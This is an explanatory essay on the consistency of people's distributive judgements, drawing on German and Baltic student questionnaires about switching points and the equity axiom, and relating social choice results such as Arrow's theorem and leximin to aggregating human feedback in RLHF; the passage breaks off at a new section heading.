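# Consistency of human value judgements and the aggregation of human feedback for AI alignment

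## Background: distributive judgements, human feedback and kinds of consistency

A distributive judgement is a person's stated view of which of two ways of sharing benefits is better for a group. Gaertner and Jungeilges (1999), in *Evaluation via Extended Orderings*, collected such judgements from students in Germany and the Baltic states. In one of their questions, a small society can spend a sum of money either on helping a seriously handicapped person learn some basic things and depend less on others, or on educating a highly intelligent child. The child is better off than the handicapped person whichever way the money is spent. The question then changes so that the same sum would educate two such children, then three, then four, while the handicapped person's gain stays the same.

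Some respondents first choose to help the handicapped person but change to helping the children once enough children would benefit. This change is called a switch, and the number of better-off beneficiaries at which it occurs is the respondent's switching point, written k*. Whether a switch reflects confusion or principle depends on which principles one accepts. A related question arises when many people's judgements must be combined into a single answer, as when developers train AI systems on human feedback. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences or judgements into a collective ranking or choice, has tools for both questions.

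### Three rules for sharing out benefits

The utilitarian sum picks the option with the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. Maximin picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. Leximin starts like maximin, but if the worst-off positions tie, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. The table illustrates the choice above with invented numbers, where a higher number means a person is better off.

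| Option | Handicapped person | Each child | Total with one child | Total with two | Total with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: help the handicapped person | 6 | 7 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| y: educate the children | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 28 |

Help is worth 5 points to the handicapped person, and education is worth 2 points to each child. The utilitarian sum therefore favours x with one or two children and y with three. Someone who accepts these numbers and follows the utilitarian rule has a switching point of three. The worst-off person has 6 points under x and 1 under y, so maximin and leximin both favour x however many children there are.

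Maximin and leximin can rank options differently. Suppose the case of two children also has an option z that puts the handicapped person at 6, one child at 6 and the other at 12. The lowest level is 6 under both x and z, so they tie under maximin. Leximin then compares the second-lowest levels, which are 7 under x and 6 under z, so it ranks x higher, even though z has the larger total (24 against 20).

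Economists usually trace maximin to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls measured benefit by an index of goods such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, not by how satisfied people are. A person who switches is not applying maximin or leximin to the case, but may well be applying the utilitarian sum or something in between.

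### From pairwise comparisons to a single score

Developers of language models collect simpler judgements. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the main method leading companies used to align their models with human values. RLHF is appealing because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes an answer good.

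The process starts with a pairwise comparison, in which a human annotator reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often annotators prefer one to the other, usually by a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's starting behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if this penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can change a large share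 of the model's responses.

Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a blunt answer and 40 a cautious one. The reward model gives each answer one score. Conitzer and colleagues describe RLHF methods as assuming that everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function, with departures from it being noise. On that assumption the 40 made a mistake, which is reasonable if the prompt asks for a sum or a date. But if they have a different view of what makes an answer good, no choice of scores is neutral, because even a tie reflects a judgement about how to weigh the 60 against the 40. This is why Halpern and colleagues say that reward modelling becomes preference aggregation once annotators really disagree.

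Other training methods have the same problem. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the comparisons still come from people who disagree. Constitutional AI has a model judge responses against a written list of principles, but Conitzer and colleagues note that somebody has to decide who has a say in the list and how to combine their views.

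### Four kinds of consistency

"Consistent" can mean four easily confused things here: that one person's answers fit together as the number of beneficiaries grows, that the person gives the same answer to the same question on another day, that preferences do not form a cycle, and that a collective decision rule gives sensible results when options or voters are added.

When the number of children grows from one question to the next, a respondent who answers x, x, y, y has switched once, at three children. A respondent who answers x, y, x, y has no single switching point, and the answers form an incoherent sequence. Someone who thinks that educating two children outweighs helping one handicapped person seems to have no reason to switch back when a third child would gain too. Gaertner and Jungeilges saw few such sequences among their German students and call them very difficult to interpret.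 They could result from a misread question as easily as from a confused view of justice.

Stability over time is hard to establish. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, remarks that most studies of this type are snapshots, and so cannot show whether their results last. He instead reports answers that students at one German university gave over roughly 15 years. Because the students changed as classes graduated, similar percentages in different years show that successive classes judge alike, but not that individuals kept the same views, since changes of mind in opposite directions could cancel out. Testing whether individuals are stable requires asking the same person the same question twice.

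Transitivity requires that anybody who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Experimenters have found that people who compare options pair by pair often violate it, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts Kenneth May's 1954 explanation that a person who prefers whichever option wins on more criteria can form such a cycle when the criteria conflict. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can violate transitivity even when every member satisfies it, which can happen with only three voters.

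| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In a group of three, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, which is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others in a pairwise vote. The result can then depend on which pairs the group votes on first. If it votes on A against B and B against C, then matches the two winners, A wins. If it starts with A against C and B against C, the final vote is between C and B, and B wins. No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

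How often cycles occur in practice is an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and options grew if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Cycles disappear when an odd number of voters differ along a single dimension, such as the tax rate, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes other points less the further they lie from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the middle voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. It is doubtful that the qualities annotators care about in a response fit on a single dimension in this way.

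The result of a collective rule can depend on which other options are included. The Borda count, for example, is a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so that A wins. If C, a slightly worse copy of B, is added, the three voters rank A, B, C and the two rank B, C, A. With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, A gets 6 and B gets 7. B now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B and none prefers C to B. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity as especially natural in language models, which can phrase one answer in dozens of ways, so that the number of paraphrases in the sample may affect what the reward model learns.

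A similar check applies when new voters arrive. If a rule chooses A for each of two separate groups of annotators, we would expect it to choose A when the groups pool their votes, but some rules do not.

### Arrow's theorem

The choice of voting rule can determine the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three respectable rules each pick a different winner. Four voters rank three options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, removes C and then has A beat B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, that for A over B, and puts B first.

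In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow approached the problem from the other end. He wrote down conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one might have to meet, and asked which rules meet them. In their modern form there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
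- Weak Pareto, Arrow's form of Pareto optimality: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everybody else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on where they put any other option.

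Under Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on each pair fails only social ordering, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which three voters rank four options, with four points for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them ABCD and the other two rank them BACD, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, giving ACDB, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though each voter still ranks A and B in the same order relative to each other.

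Independence concerns changes of opinion about a fixed set of options, whereas the test with the near-copy C above added an option. Arrow blurred the two by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote. Critics give up this condition more readily than Arrow's others. Its defenders point to manipulation, since the voter who moved B to the bottom may have been lying to help A. Its critics reply that rankings of a third option can carry relevant information. For example, it is not obvious that a collective ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush in the 2000 United States presidential election should ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues side with the critics and write that, for rankings, weakening independence is the general way to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

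### Comparing how well off people are

The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give the aggregation rule more information. Arrow allowed the rule to use only each person's ranking of the options, because he thought comparing well-being between people was meaningless. But the equity axiom cannot be stated without such a comparison. It requires the rule to choose the option that is better for the worse-off person when that person is worse off under both options and the two people prefer different ones.

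Individual rankings do not show who is better off than whom, as an example that Gaertner and Jungeilges take from the economist Amartya Sen illustrates. Three people share a cake, and each wants as much of it as possible. In the first case, the choice is between shares of 4/5, 1/10 and 1/10 and shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. In the second, it is between 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 and 1/10, 9/20 and 9/20. Person 1 prefers the first division in both cases and the other two prefer the second, so the rankings are the same. But if only cake matters to how well off they are, person 1 is the best off in the first case and the worst off in the second. Someone concerned for the worst-off would therefore side with the other two in the first case and with person 1 in the second. Arrow's conditions do not strictly forbid treating the cases differently, since the options are different, but the individual rankings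 provide no reason to do so.

Sen distinguished two comparisons that would supply the reason. A level comparison says that one person is better off than another. A unit comparison says how large one person's gain is relative to another's. Maximin, leximin and the equity axiom need level comparisons, while the utilitarian sum needs unit comparisons, such as the 5 points against 2 in the table. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is measured on a separate scale for each person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if either levels or units can be compared across people, some rules meet the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions.

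A pairwise comparison in RLHF records only that an annotator preferred one response to another. It doesn't record how much was at stake for the annotator or how well off he or she was to begin with. Respondents to Gaertner and Jungeilges' questionnaire knew who would be better off than whom under each option, but not by how much.

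## The Osnabrück and Baltic questionnaires

Gaertner and Jungeilges wrote their questionnaire to find out whether people have a switching point. They took the idea from earlier questionnaires by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel. Between 1989 and 1994 they gave six stories to eight groups of undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück, and in the 1997/98 academic year they gave the same stories to 67 students in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All the respondents studied economics or business administration. None had yet taken a course on welfare economics or theories of justice, so they were probably not repeating what they had been taught about Rawls. Gaertner and Jungeilges circulated the results as a discussion paper in 1999 and published them in *Social Choice and Welfare* in 2002.

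### Six stories with four questions each

Every story offers two options, x and y. One person or group is worst off under both but does better under x, while everyone else does better under y. Three variants follow the base question, and each adds one more better-off party to those who gain from y.

In the story of the handicapped person, the children would learn languages and natural sciences. The second child is somewhat more intelligent than the first and would benefit a little more. The questionnaire explains that a third child can be included because of economies of scale or because a talented teacher can take several pupils at once. Each question comes with a ranking of positions, where a position is one person's situation under one option.

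In another story, a country has just got rid of a dictatorship that ruined the economy. A group of international banks offers a large loan on easy terms, provided that employees have neither the right to strike nor a free choice of occupation for the foreseeable future. If the government accepts (y), large enterprises recover first. If it refuses (x), it can restore the rights it promised, but the economy must recover without the loan. The employees are the worst-off group either way. In the variants, the loan grows so that it also benefits the owners of small and medium-sized businesses, then civil servants, then pensioners.

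The other four stories are simpler:

- **Famine or environment.** A government with an unexpected surplus can pay for aid against hunger in sub-Saharan Africa (x) or for cleaning up the North Sea (y). The variants add cleaner air near power plants, cleaner rivers and less traffic noise.
- **Dialysis or vitamins.** A country short of foreign currency can import dialysis machines (x) or vitamin pills and tropical fruit for pregnant women (y). As prices fall, the same money also supplies small children, then adolescents, then manual workers.
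- **Dialysis or wine.** The country can import dialysis machines (x) or expensive Bordeaux wine for its better-off citizens (y). Falling prices let further groups buy the wine.
- **Clothing or wine.** The choice is between cheap clothing for the needy (x) and the same wine (y).

Gaertner and Jungeilges coded x as 0 and y as 1, so each respondent's four answers to a story form one of sixteen sequences, from 0000 to 1111. The sequence 0111 means a switching point of two, 0011 a switching point of three and 0001 a switching point of four. The equity axiom concerns a conflict between two people, and only the base question presents one, so every sequence that starts with 0 satisfies the axiom, even if the respondent switches later. The sequence 0000 is ambiguous because a respondent who would never abandon the worst-off person gives the same four answers as one who would do so for a fifth child.

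Half of the Osnabrück groups saw the ranking of positions in symbols, and the other half read a longer description in words. Gaertner and Jungeilges compared the two versions year by year and found no significant difference in any story. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the presentation didn't matter, because the groups had only 60 to 90 members and some of the gaps were wide. In 1993, 59% of one group and 37% of the other always sided with the employees against the loan.

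### How the answers varied from story to story

The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the eight Osnabrück groups, and the percentages for the Baltic students. "Switched" is the total of 0001, 0011 and 0111.

| Story | Osnabrück: always x | Osnabrück: switched | Osnabrück: always y | Baltic: always x | Baltic: switched | Baltic: always y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handicapped person or children | 42–72 | 20–43 | 4–14 | 3 | 52 | 24 |
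| Famine or environment | 30–46 | 6–26 | 23–35 | 12 | 30 | 31 |
| Dialysis or vitamins | 30–57 | 15–46 | 19–26 | 22 | 37 | 13 |
| Dialysis or wine | 94–100 | 0–5 | 0–3 | 73 | 24 | 0 |
| Clothing or wine | 79–92 | 3–19 | 0–3 | 52 | 42 | 0 |
| Rights or loan | 37–74 | 9–38 | 15–23 | 15 | 43 | 28 |

Almost no respondents at Osnabrück gave up dialysis machines so that more people could have wine. When clothing replaced dialysis, a few more switched to the wine, which Gaertner and Jungeilges take as a sign that the students distinguished between degrees of need. The wine stories cannot show which rule the students followed, because someone who applies leximin always chooses dialysis, and so does a utilitarian who thinks that four groups of wine drinkers gain less in total than the kidney patients. The stories are more useful for checking that respondents considered what was at stake and did not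 simply count groups.

The vitamins story keeps the dialysis machines but replaces the wine with something people need. Switching rises to between 15% and 46%, and about a fifth to a quarter of each Osnabrück group choose y from the start. In these data, a person's switching point k* therefore depends on the conflict, so a k* measured in a story about kidneys can't be applied to one about clothing.

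The famine story split the students into two groups. Some explained that environmental protection conserves the earth, others that people come before the environment, and others that the environment comes before people. Gaertner and Jungeilges point out that only in this story could German students expect to benefit from y themselves, so they were no longer judging as outsiders. The story also gives no group sizes, so students could not compare the number of "those who suffer from famine" with the number of "people who live near rivers". In the story of the handicapped person, many students who switched gave the number of people helped as their reason.

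### A rule that produces a switching point

A respondent who answers 0011 may be following a rule. Gaertner had proposed a family of such rules in 1992, and they work like a Borda count applied to positions instead of options. Each member of society ranks all the positions, and each position gets as many points as there are positions below it. In the base question everyone agrees on the ranking, so one copy of it is enough:

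| Position | Points |
|---|---|
| Child with education (y) | 3 |
| Child without education (x) | 2 |
| Handicapped person with help (x) | 1 |
| Handicapped person without help (y) | 0 |

Option x gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and option y gets 3 + 0 = 3, so the two-person case is a tie with these linear weights.

To favour the worse-off person, the rule applies a function φ to the points before adding them. The function must be strictly concave, which means it rises by less and less as the points increase. Option x then scores φ(1) + φ(2) and option y scores φ(0) + φ(3). The step from 0 to 1 now counts for more than the step from 2 to 3, so x wins, as the equity axiom requires. If φ is the square root, x scores 1 + 1.41 = 2.41 and y scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73.

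In the theoretical part of their paper, Gaertner and Jungeilges add further people, each with positions under x and y that are both higher than any existing position. A third person has 4 points under x and 5 under y, a fourth has 6 and 7, and so on. Choosing x always gives the worst-off person a gain of √1 − √0 = 1. The first better-off person loses √3 − √2, the second loses √5 − √4, and each one after that loses even less.

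| Better-off people | Loss to the newest | Total loss to the better-off | Gain to the worst-off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | x |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 1 | x |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 | x |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1 | x |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1 | y |

The square-root rule thus protects the worst-off person against up to four better-off people and turns at the fifth.

That number depends heavily on how the newcomers' positions fit into the ranking. In the questionnaire, every child with an education ranks above every child without one. With two children, the positions under x then get 1, 2 and 3 points, and those under y get 0, 4 and 5. The square roots of these points add up to 4.15 for x and 4.24 for y, so the rule now switches to y at the second child. Each child still prefers the same option and is still better off than the handicapped person. But the number of positions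 between a child's two positions has changed, and the rule treats that number as a measure of how much the child gains. The Borda count has the same weakness when somebody adds a near-copy of an option.

With other functions, the choice switches to the children later. On the questionnaire's ranking, it switches at the third child with the cube root and at the fourth with the fourth root, while with the fifth root the handicapped person still has priority over four children. With weights of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, where each step is half the last, the choice never switches, however many children gain. Someone's switching point therefore roughly measures how concave their φ would have to be, or in Gaertner and Jungeilges' terms, how strongly they care about equity.

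The rule can also be used to separate switches from incoherent sequences. If φ is increasing, each extra child moves the balance towards y, so the rule cannot produce a switch to y and then back to x. It can produce 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and also 1111 if the weights are not concave. No such φ produces any of the other eleven sequences. The utilitarian sum gives the same division if each child's gain is positive and the handicapped person's gain stays fixed. This does not mean that the students calculated their answers this way, but a single switch from x to y need not be treated as incoherent.

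Society would still have to settle on one φ, but its members have different switching points. Gaertner and Jungeilges acknowledge that this creates a second aggregation problem inside the first. The second problem may be easier, because switching points lie on a single scale. If every member prefers a collective switching point closer to their own, then by Black's median voter theorem the median switching point beats every other in a majority vote.

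### Incoherent sequences and the Baltic students

In the story of the handicapped person, 8 of the 591 Osnabrück students questioned up to 1994 gave one of the eleven sequences that the rule cannot produce. Of the 67 Baltic students, 14 did so, or about 21%. Among these 14, one answered 1000 and another 1100, so both switched once, but in the opposite direction, from the children to the handicapped person. The other twelve switched more than once.

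The Baltic students may have misunderstood the questions because they answered in English, although their programme was taught in English. Gaertner and Jungeilges say that they do not know the reason. Their figures for the other stories suggest that language was not the only cause. The same 67 students produced only two irregular sequences on dialysis or wine, but 18 on famine or environment and 18 on dialysis or vitamins. At Osnabrück too, most irregular answers came from the famine and vitamins stories. People seem to become confused when they find the choice hard, although confusion is also less likely to show in their answers when one option is clearly better.

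Between 3% and 15% of each Osnabrück group gave the irregular sequence 1110 in response to the famine story, choosing the environment three times and then aid for Africa when less traffic noise was added to the environmental option. Gaertner and Jungeilges suggest a misreading or a last-minute change of mind. These respondents may also have objected to giving another benefit to people who already had several. Their reason would then be the growing gap between the groups, which neither rank weights nor the utilitarian sum can express. The students wrote too little about this choice to show which explanation is right.

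Only two of the 67 Baltic students always helped the handicapped person, whereas the share in the Osnabrück groups never fell below 42%. Confusion cannot explain this, the main Baltic result. If every irregular Baltic sequence came from someone answering at random, the 14 irregular sequences would imply about 20 people guessing, because random answers are irregular 11 times in 16. Six of those 20 would have given a regular sequence by luck. That leaves some 47 students who were not guessing, and almost none of them helped the handicapped person throughout. Most switched at once. The sequence 0111 accounts for 34% of the Baltic answers and 0011 for 18%, and nobody waited until the fourth child to switch. About two-thirds met the equity axiom in the base question, compared with 85% or more at Osnabrück.

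Gaertner and Jungeilges attribute the gap to history. They write that the Soviet authorities had shown little concern for people with disabilities, and that the need to catch up economically seemed to crowd out other considerations. In support, they note that the share of Baltic students who always preferred the loan to basic rights (28%) was close to the share who always preferred to educate the children (24%), as if both groups put investment first. The questionnaire did not ask about any of this, so their explanation is a conjecture. The sample is also a weak basis for statements about three countries, since most of its members studied in Vilnius and only nine in Tartu.

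In *A comparative study of equity judgements in Lithuania and Norway*, Jungeilges and Theisen (2008) also found a gap between countries, with Norwegian respondents much more likely than Lithuanians to decide in line with Rawls's difference principle. They too relate the gap to the two countries' history and prospects, and found that answers depended strongly on the story.

### Did Osnabrück students change their minds?

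From their first four years of data, Gaertner and Jungeilges concluded that Osnabrück students seemed to have stable judgements, except in 1993, when they showed less consideration for the handicapped person. In 2003, looking back, Gaertner concluded the opposite. The next table lists the percentages for every group's answers about the handicapped person and the children, and marks the five groups he compared.

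| Year | Students | Met the equity axiom | Always helped the handicapped person | Switched | In Gaertner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 83 | 92.8 | 66.3 | 26.5 | no |
| 1989 | 65 | 92.3 | 72.3 | 19.8 | yes |
| 1990 | 62 | 93.5 | 66.1 | 27.3 | no |
| 1990 | 93 | 90.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 | yes |
| 1993 | 81 | 87.7 | 49.4 | 38.3 | yes |
| 1993 | 79 | 84.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | no |
| 1994 | 65 | 92.2 | 61.5 | 29.2 | no |
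| 1994 | 63 | 85.7 | 60.3 | 25.4 | no |
| 2002 | 80 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 46.3 | yes |
| 2003 | 99 | 85.9 | 32.3 | 51.5 | yes |

In the marked groups, agreement with the equity axiom fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 85.9%, but the share who helped the handicapped person regardless of the number of children fell by more than half. The share answering 1111 rose only from 7.7% to 12.1%. Most of the change came from more students switching to the children as their number grew, usually early. In 2003, 24% switched at the second child, 23% at the third and 4% at the fourth. If each group had decided the four questions by majority vote, the 65 students of 1989 would have helped the handicapped person every time. The students of 2003 would have helped the handicapped person rather than two children by 60 votes to 39, but would have educated the children once there were three, also by 60 to 39.

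Answers to the story about rights and the loan shifted in the same direction. Between 1989 and 2003, the share of respondents who always put the employees' rights first fell from 73.9% to 36.4%, while the share who switched rose from 9.2% to 32.3%. For this story, agreement with the equity axiom also fell noticeably, from 83.1% to 70.7%.

The groups differed in age, sex and background, so Gaertner tested whether the trend held after controlling for these differences. He ran a probit regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a respondent changes the probability of a particular answer, on the 418 students in the five marked groups. He included the number of semesters since the first survey as one of the characteristics. For the handicapped person and the children, the coefficient on time was −0.028 for always helping her and +0.022 for switching, both significant at the 1% level.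 The first coefficient means that an average student's probability of always helping her fell by roughly 30 percentage points over 14 years. The coefficient for meeting the equity axiom was also negative, but too small to distinguish from zero. For rights and the loan, time had a significant effect on all three outcomes, though only at the 10% level for switching.

Most of the other characteristics explained little. Parents' occupations made no detectable difference, nor did studying business instead of economics. Women with work experience were less steadfast in favouring help for the handicapped person than women without it, but men showed no such difference. Gaertner suspects that some of the men had met people with disabilities during the civilian service that Germany offered as an alternative to military service.

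The trend is probably real, but it is less certain than the significance levels suggest. Time has only five values in the regression, one for each group, so anything peculiar to a group counts as an effect of its year. The 1994 groups, which came after the low figures of 1993, show how much this could matter. At least 60% of their respondents always helped the handicapped person, about as many as in 1990. Gaertner mentions the resemblance in a note, and he reasonably left these groups out of the regression because he had no personal details for them. But including them in the table turns the steady decline into a fall, a recovery and another fall. The figures for 2002 and 2003 are still the lowest in the series, so something had changed by then, though two groups are too few to show whether the change lasted.

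Gaertner offers several explanations. Several students commented that investment in education improves a country's prospects and wealth, which makes y a choice for efficiency. German universities had taken in more students without a matching increase in funding, and the PISA studies, which compare the skills of school pupils across countries, had reflected badly on German schools. Both may have led respondents to give education more weight. For the story about the loan, he thinks that the word "strike" brings trade unions to mind and that students may have come to see unions differently. Gaertner did not test any of these explanations, and PISA cannot account for the low figures of 1993, seven years before its first round.

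### What else changes between the questions

The questions differ in more than the number of beneficiaries, so a switch may not be a judgement about numbers. The second child gains a little more than the first, and the reasons given for the third imply that education has become better value for money. In the vitamins and wine stories, y also becomes better value because its price falls while the price of x stays the same. A student who switches may think that more people now deserve help, or that a sensible government should take a bargain. The totals don't distinguish between these reasons, but switches made for the second might disappear if the story offered equal bargains on both sides.

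The first variant of the famine story has a different flaw, which is that it gives respondents an extra reason to stay with x. The surplus is larger than expected, so both programmes expand and the people suffering from hunger gain more under x than before. In all the stories except the one about the handicapped person, k* also counts groups rather than people. The employees in the loan story may well outnumber the owners of large enterprises many times over, so a respondent who always sides with the employees could be a utilitarian who counts individuals.

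Every respondent also saw the questions in the same order, with the better-off side growing each time. Some people may stick to their first answer to appear firm, while others may guess that a series of nearly identical questions is meant to elicit a change. Jungeilges and Theisen (2010), in *State dependence in sequential equity judgements*, examined this problem in a similar experiment, using statistical methods that separate the influence of a person's earlier answers from lasting differences between people. Most of their respondents followed the equity axiom at first, and many later abandoned it. Earlier answers influenced later ones but did not explain the whole pattern, and differences between individuals also mattered. So the order of the questions probably affects where people switch, but it is not the only reason they switch. A cleaner test would show each respondent a single version,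 or present the versions in random order.

The rankings also leave out how people came to be badly off. Gaertner and Schwettmann (2007), in *Equity, Responsibility and the Cultural Dimension*, used the questionnaire at German, Austrian and Slovenian universities and altered two of the stories to bring in responsibility. Responsibility made an important difference to the answers when respondents could attribute it to particular people. Neither the equity axiom nor the rank-weighting rule can take account of this, because both treat two cases alike if the ranking of positions is the same, whatever anyone did to end up at the bottom. The study also found that answers differed with the respondents' cultural environment, but that these differences narrowed somewhat over its fifteen years.

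## From two people to many: what the equity axiom commits one to

The equity axiom covers only conflicts between two people, so a student who would help the handicapped person rather than educate one child, but would educate three children rather than help her, still satisfies it. But a larger conflict can often be split into a series of two-person ones. Anyone who accepts the axiom for each of these, and whose ranking of options is transitive, cannot switch to educating the children, however many there are.

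### The axiom in symbols

Write uᵢ(x) for how well off person i is under option x. As d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977) define it in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, the axiom makes x better than y whenever two people i and j satisfy

uᵢ(y) < uᵢ(x) < uⱼ(x) < uⱼ(y)

and everybody else is equally well off under both options. Person i is worse off than j either way and prefers x, while j prefers y. The sizes of the gain and the loss do not matter. Person i may gain almost nothing and j may lose nearly everything that separates them, as long as j stays ahead.

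Economists call the condition Hammond equity, after Peter Hammond, who introduced it in 1976. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017), in *Hammond’s Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities*, compare it with an ordinary transfer of income, in which the poorer person receives exactly what the richer one gives up. If we know only who is better off than whom, we cannot say that one person's gain in well-being equals the other's loss, because another equally good scale would make them unequal. But on every such scale, the two people's new levels lie between their old ones. Hammond's condition treats any change of that kind as an improvement, and the version that Gravel and colleagues use also lets the two people end up level.

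Sen had proposed a weaker requirement in 1973, the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, the best division of a fixed sum must give that person more income than the other. The axiom does not specify how much more, so it still allows one person's gains to be weighed against another's losses, which Hammond's condition rules out.

### One step at a time

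Suppose one person is at 1 and three others are at 20, written (1; 20, 20, 20). A policy would raise the first person to 5 and lower the others to 10. The table breaks this change into small steps.

| Distribution | Change from the line above | Why it is better |
|---|---|---|
| (1; 20, 20, 20) | | |
| (2; 10, 20, 20) | Worst-off person gains 1, one other loses 10 | Equity axiom |
| (3; 10, 10, 20) | Worst-off person gains 1, another loses 10 | Equity axiom |
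| (4; 10, 10, 10) | Worst-off person gains 1, the last one loses 10 | Equity axiom |
| (5; 10, 10, 10) | Worst-off person gains 1, nobody loses | Pareto |

By transitivity, (5; 10, 10, 10) is better than (1; 20, 20, 20), although the worst-off person gains only 4 points and the others lose a total of 30. The same argument works for any number of people. If a thousand others start at 20, we can divide the 4 points into a thousand steps of 0.004, each of which takes 10 points from one more person. Every step still satisfies the axiom, so a person who accepts them all has no switching point.

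A principle for ranking distributions should cover these intermediate distributions too, though a switcher might object that nobody ever has to choose between them. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, treat every conceivable distribution as a test case for a moral theory, whether or not anyone could bring it about.

d'Aspremont and Gevers turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem, using an argument of Hammond's. They consider rules that produce a complete and transitive ranking from any set of numbers for people's well-being. Leximin is the only such rule that satisfies the equity axiom and three further conditions:

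- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on how well off people are under those two options.
- Strong Pareto: if at least one person is better off under x and nobody is worse off, x is better than y. If everyone is equally well off under both, the options tie.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person is at which level.

Independence and Pareto together let us write options as lists of numbers and ignore everything else about them. We need anonymity when the worst-off person changes. If the policy led to (10; 5, 10, 10) instead, the person who started at 1 would no longer be the worst off, so the steps in the table would not reach this result. Anonymity makes this result exactly as good as (5; 10, 10, 10), which the steps do reach.

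The table uses Pareto only for convenience, since the third step could have raised the worst-off person directly from 3 to 5. Pareto is needed when the highest position also rises, as in a move from (1; 20, 20, 20) to (5; 10, 10, 30), because steps that bring two people closer together can never raise anyone above 20. Without Pareto, one could accept the equity axiom and still reject this move, for example by preferring distributions whose highest position is lower. Gravel and colleagues prove that leximin ranks one distribution above another exactly when a finite series of equity steps, swaps of position and Pareto improvements leads from the worse to the better.

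### People who are not affected

In the second line of the table, two people stay at 20. The base question in the questionnaire had no such bystanders, so a student who chose to help the handicapped person has accepted the axiom only for a society of two. Extending that answer to larger groups requires a further condition called separability, under which people whose welfare is the same under every option do not affect the ranking, whatever that level is. If their level makes no difference, it is natural to think that their presence makes none either, and the two-person answer then carries over to every step. The theorem above does not mention separability because its version of the equity axiom already applies whatever the bystanders' levels are.

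d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if a rule uses only comparisons of levels and satisfies separability, independence, Pareto and anonymity, it must either always side with the worse-off person in a two-person conflict or always side with the better-off one. The rule that always sides with the better-off is leximax, which gives priority to the highest position, then to the second highest, and so on. Rejecting leximax therefore leaves only leximin.

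This bears on the questionnaires, because the ranking of positions gave students this kind of information. The rank-weighting rule that Gaertner proposed in 1992 produces switching points from such a ranking, but it violates separability. With square-root weights, it favours the handicapped person over one child by 2.41 to 1.73. If we add two people whom the decision does not affect, and whose level lies between the child's levels with and without an education, they add four positions to the ranking below the educated child, whose position goes from 3 points to 7. The bystanders contribute equally to both sides. Without their contributions, the comparison is now 2.41 to 2.65, and the rule favours the child. It is hard to see why the presence of two unaffected people should count against the handicapped person.

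If we compare gains and losses instead of levels, then independence, Pareto and anonymity lead to the utilitarian sum. So a switcher who wants to ignore bystanders has to use some information about how much people gain. The stories supplied this informally, since anyone can see that dialysis matters more to a patient than wine does to a drinker.

### Giving up the axiom where little is at stake for the worst-off

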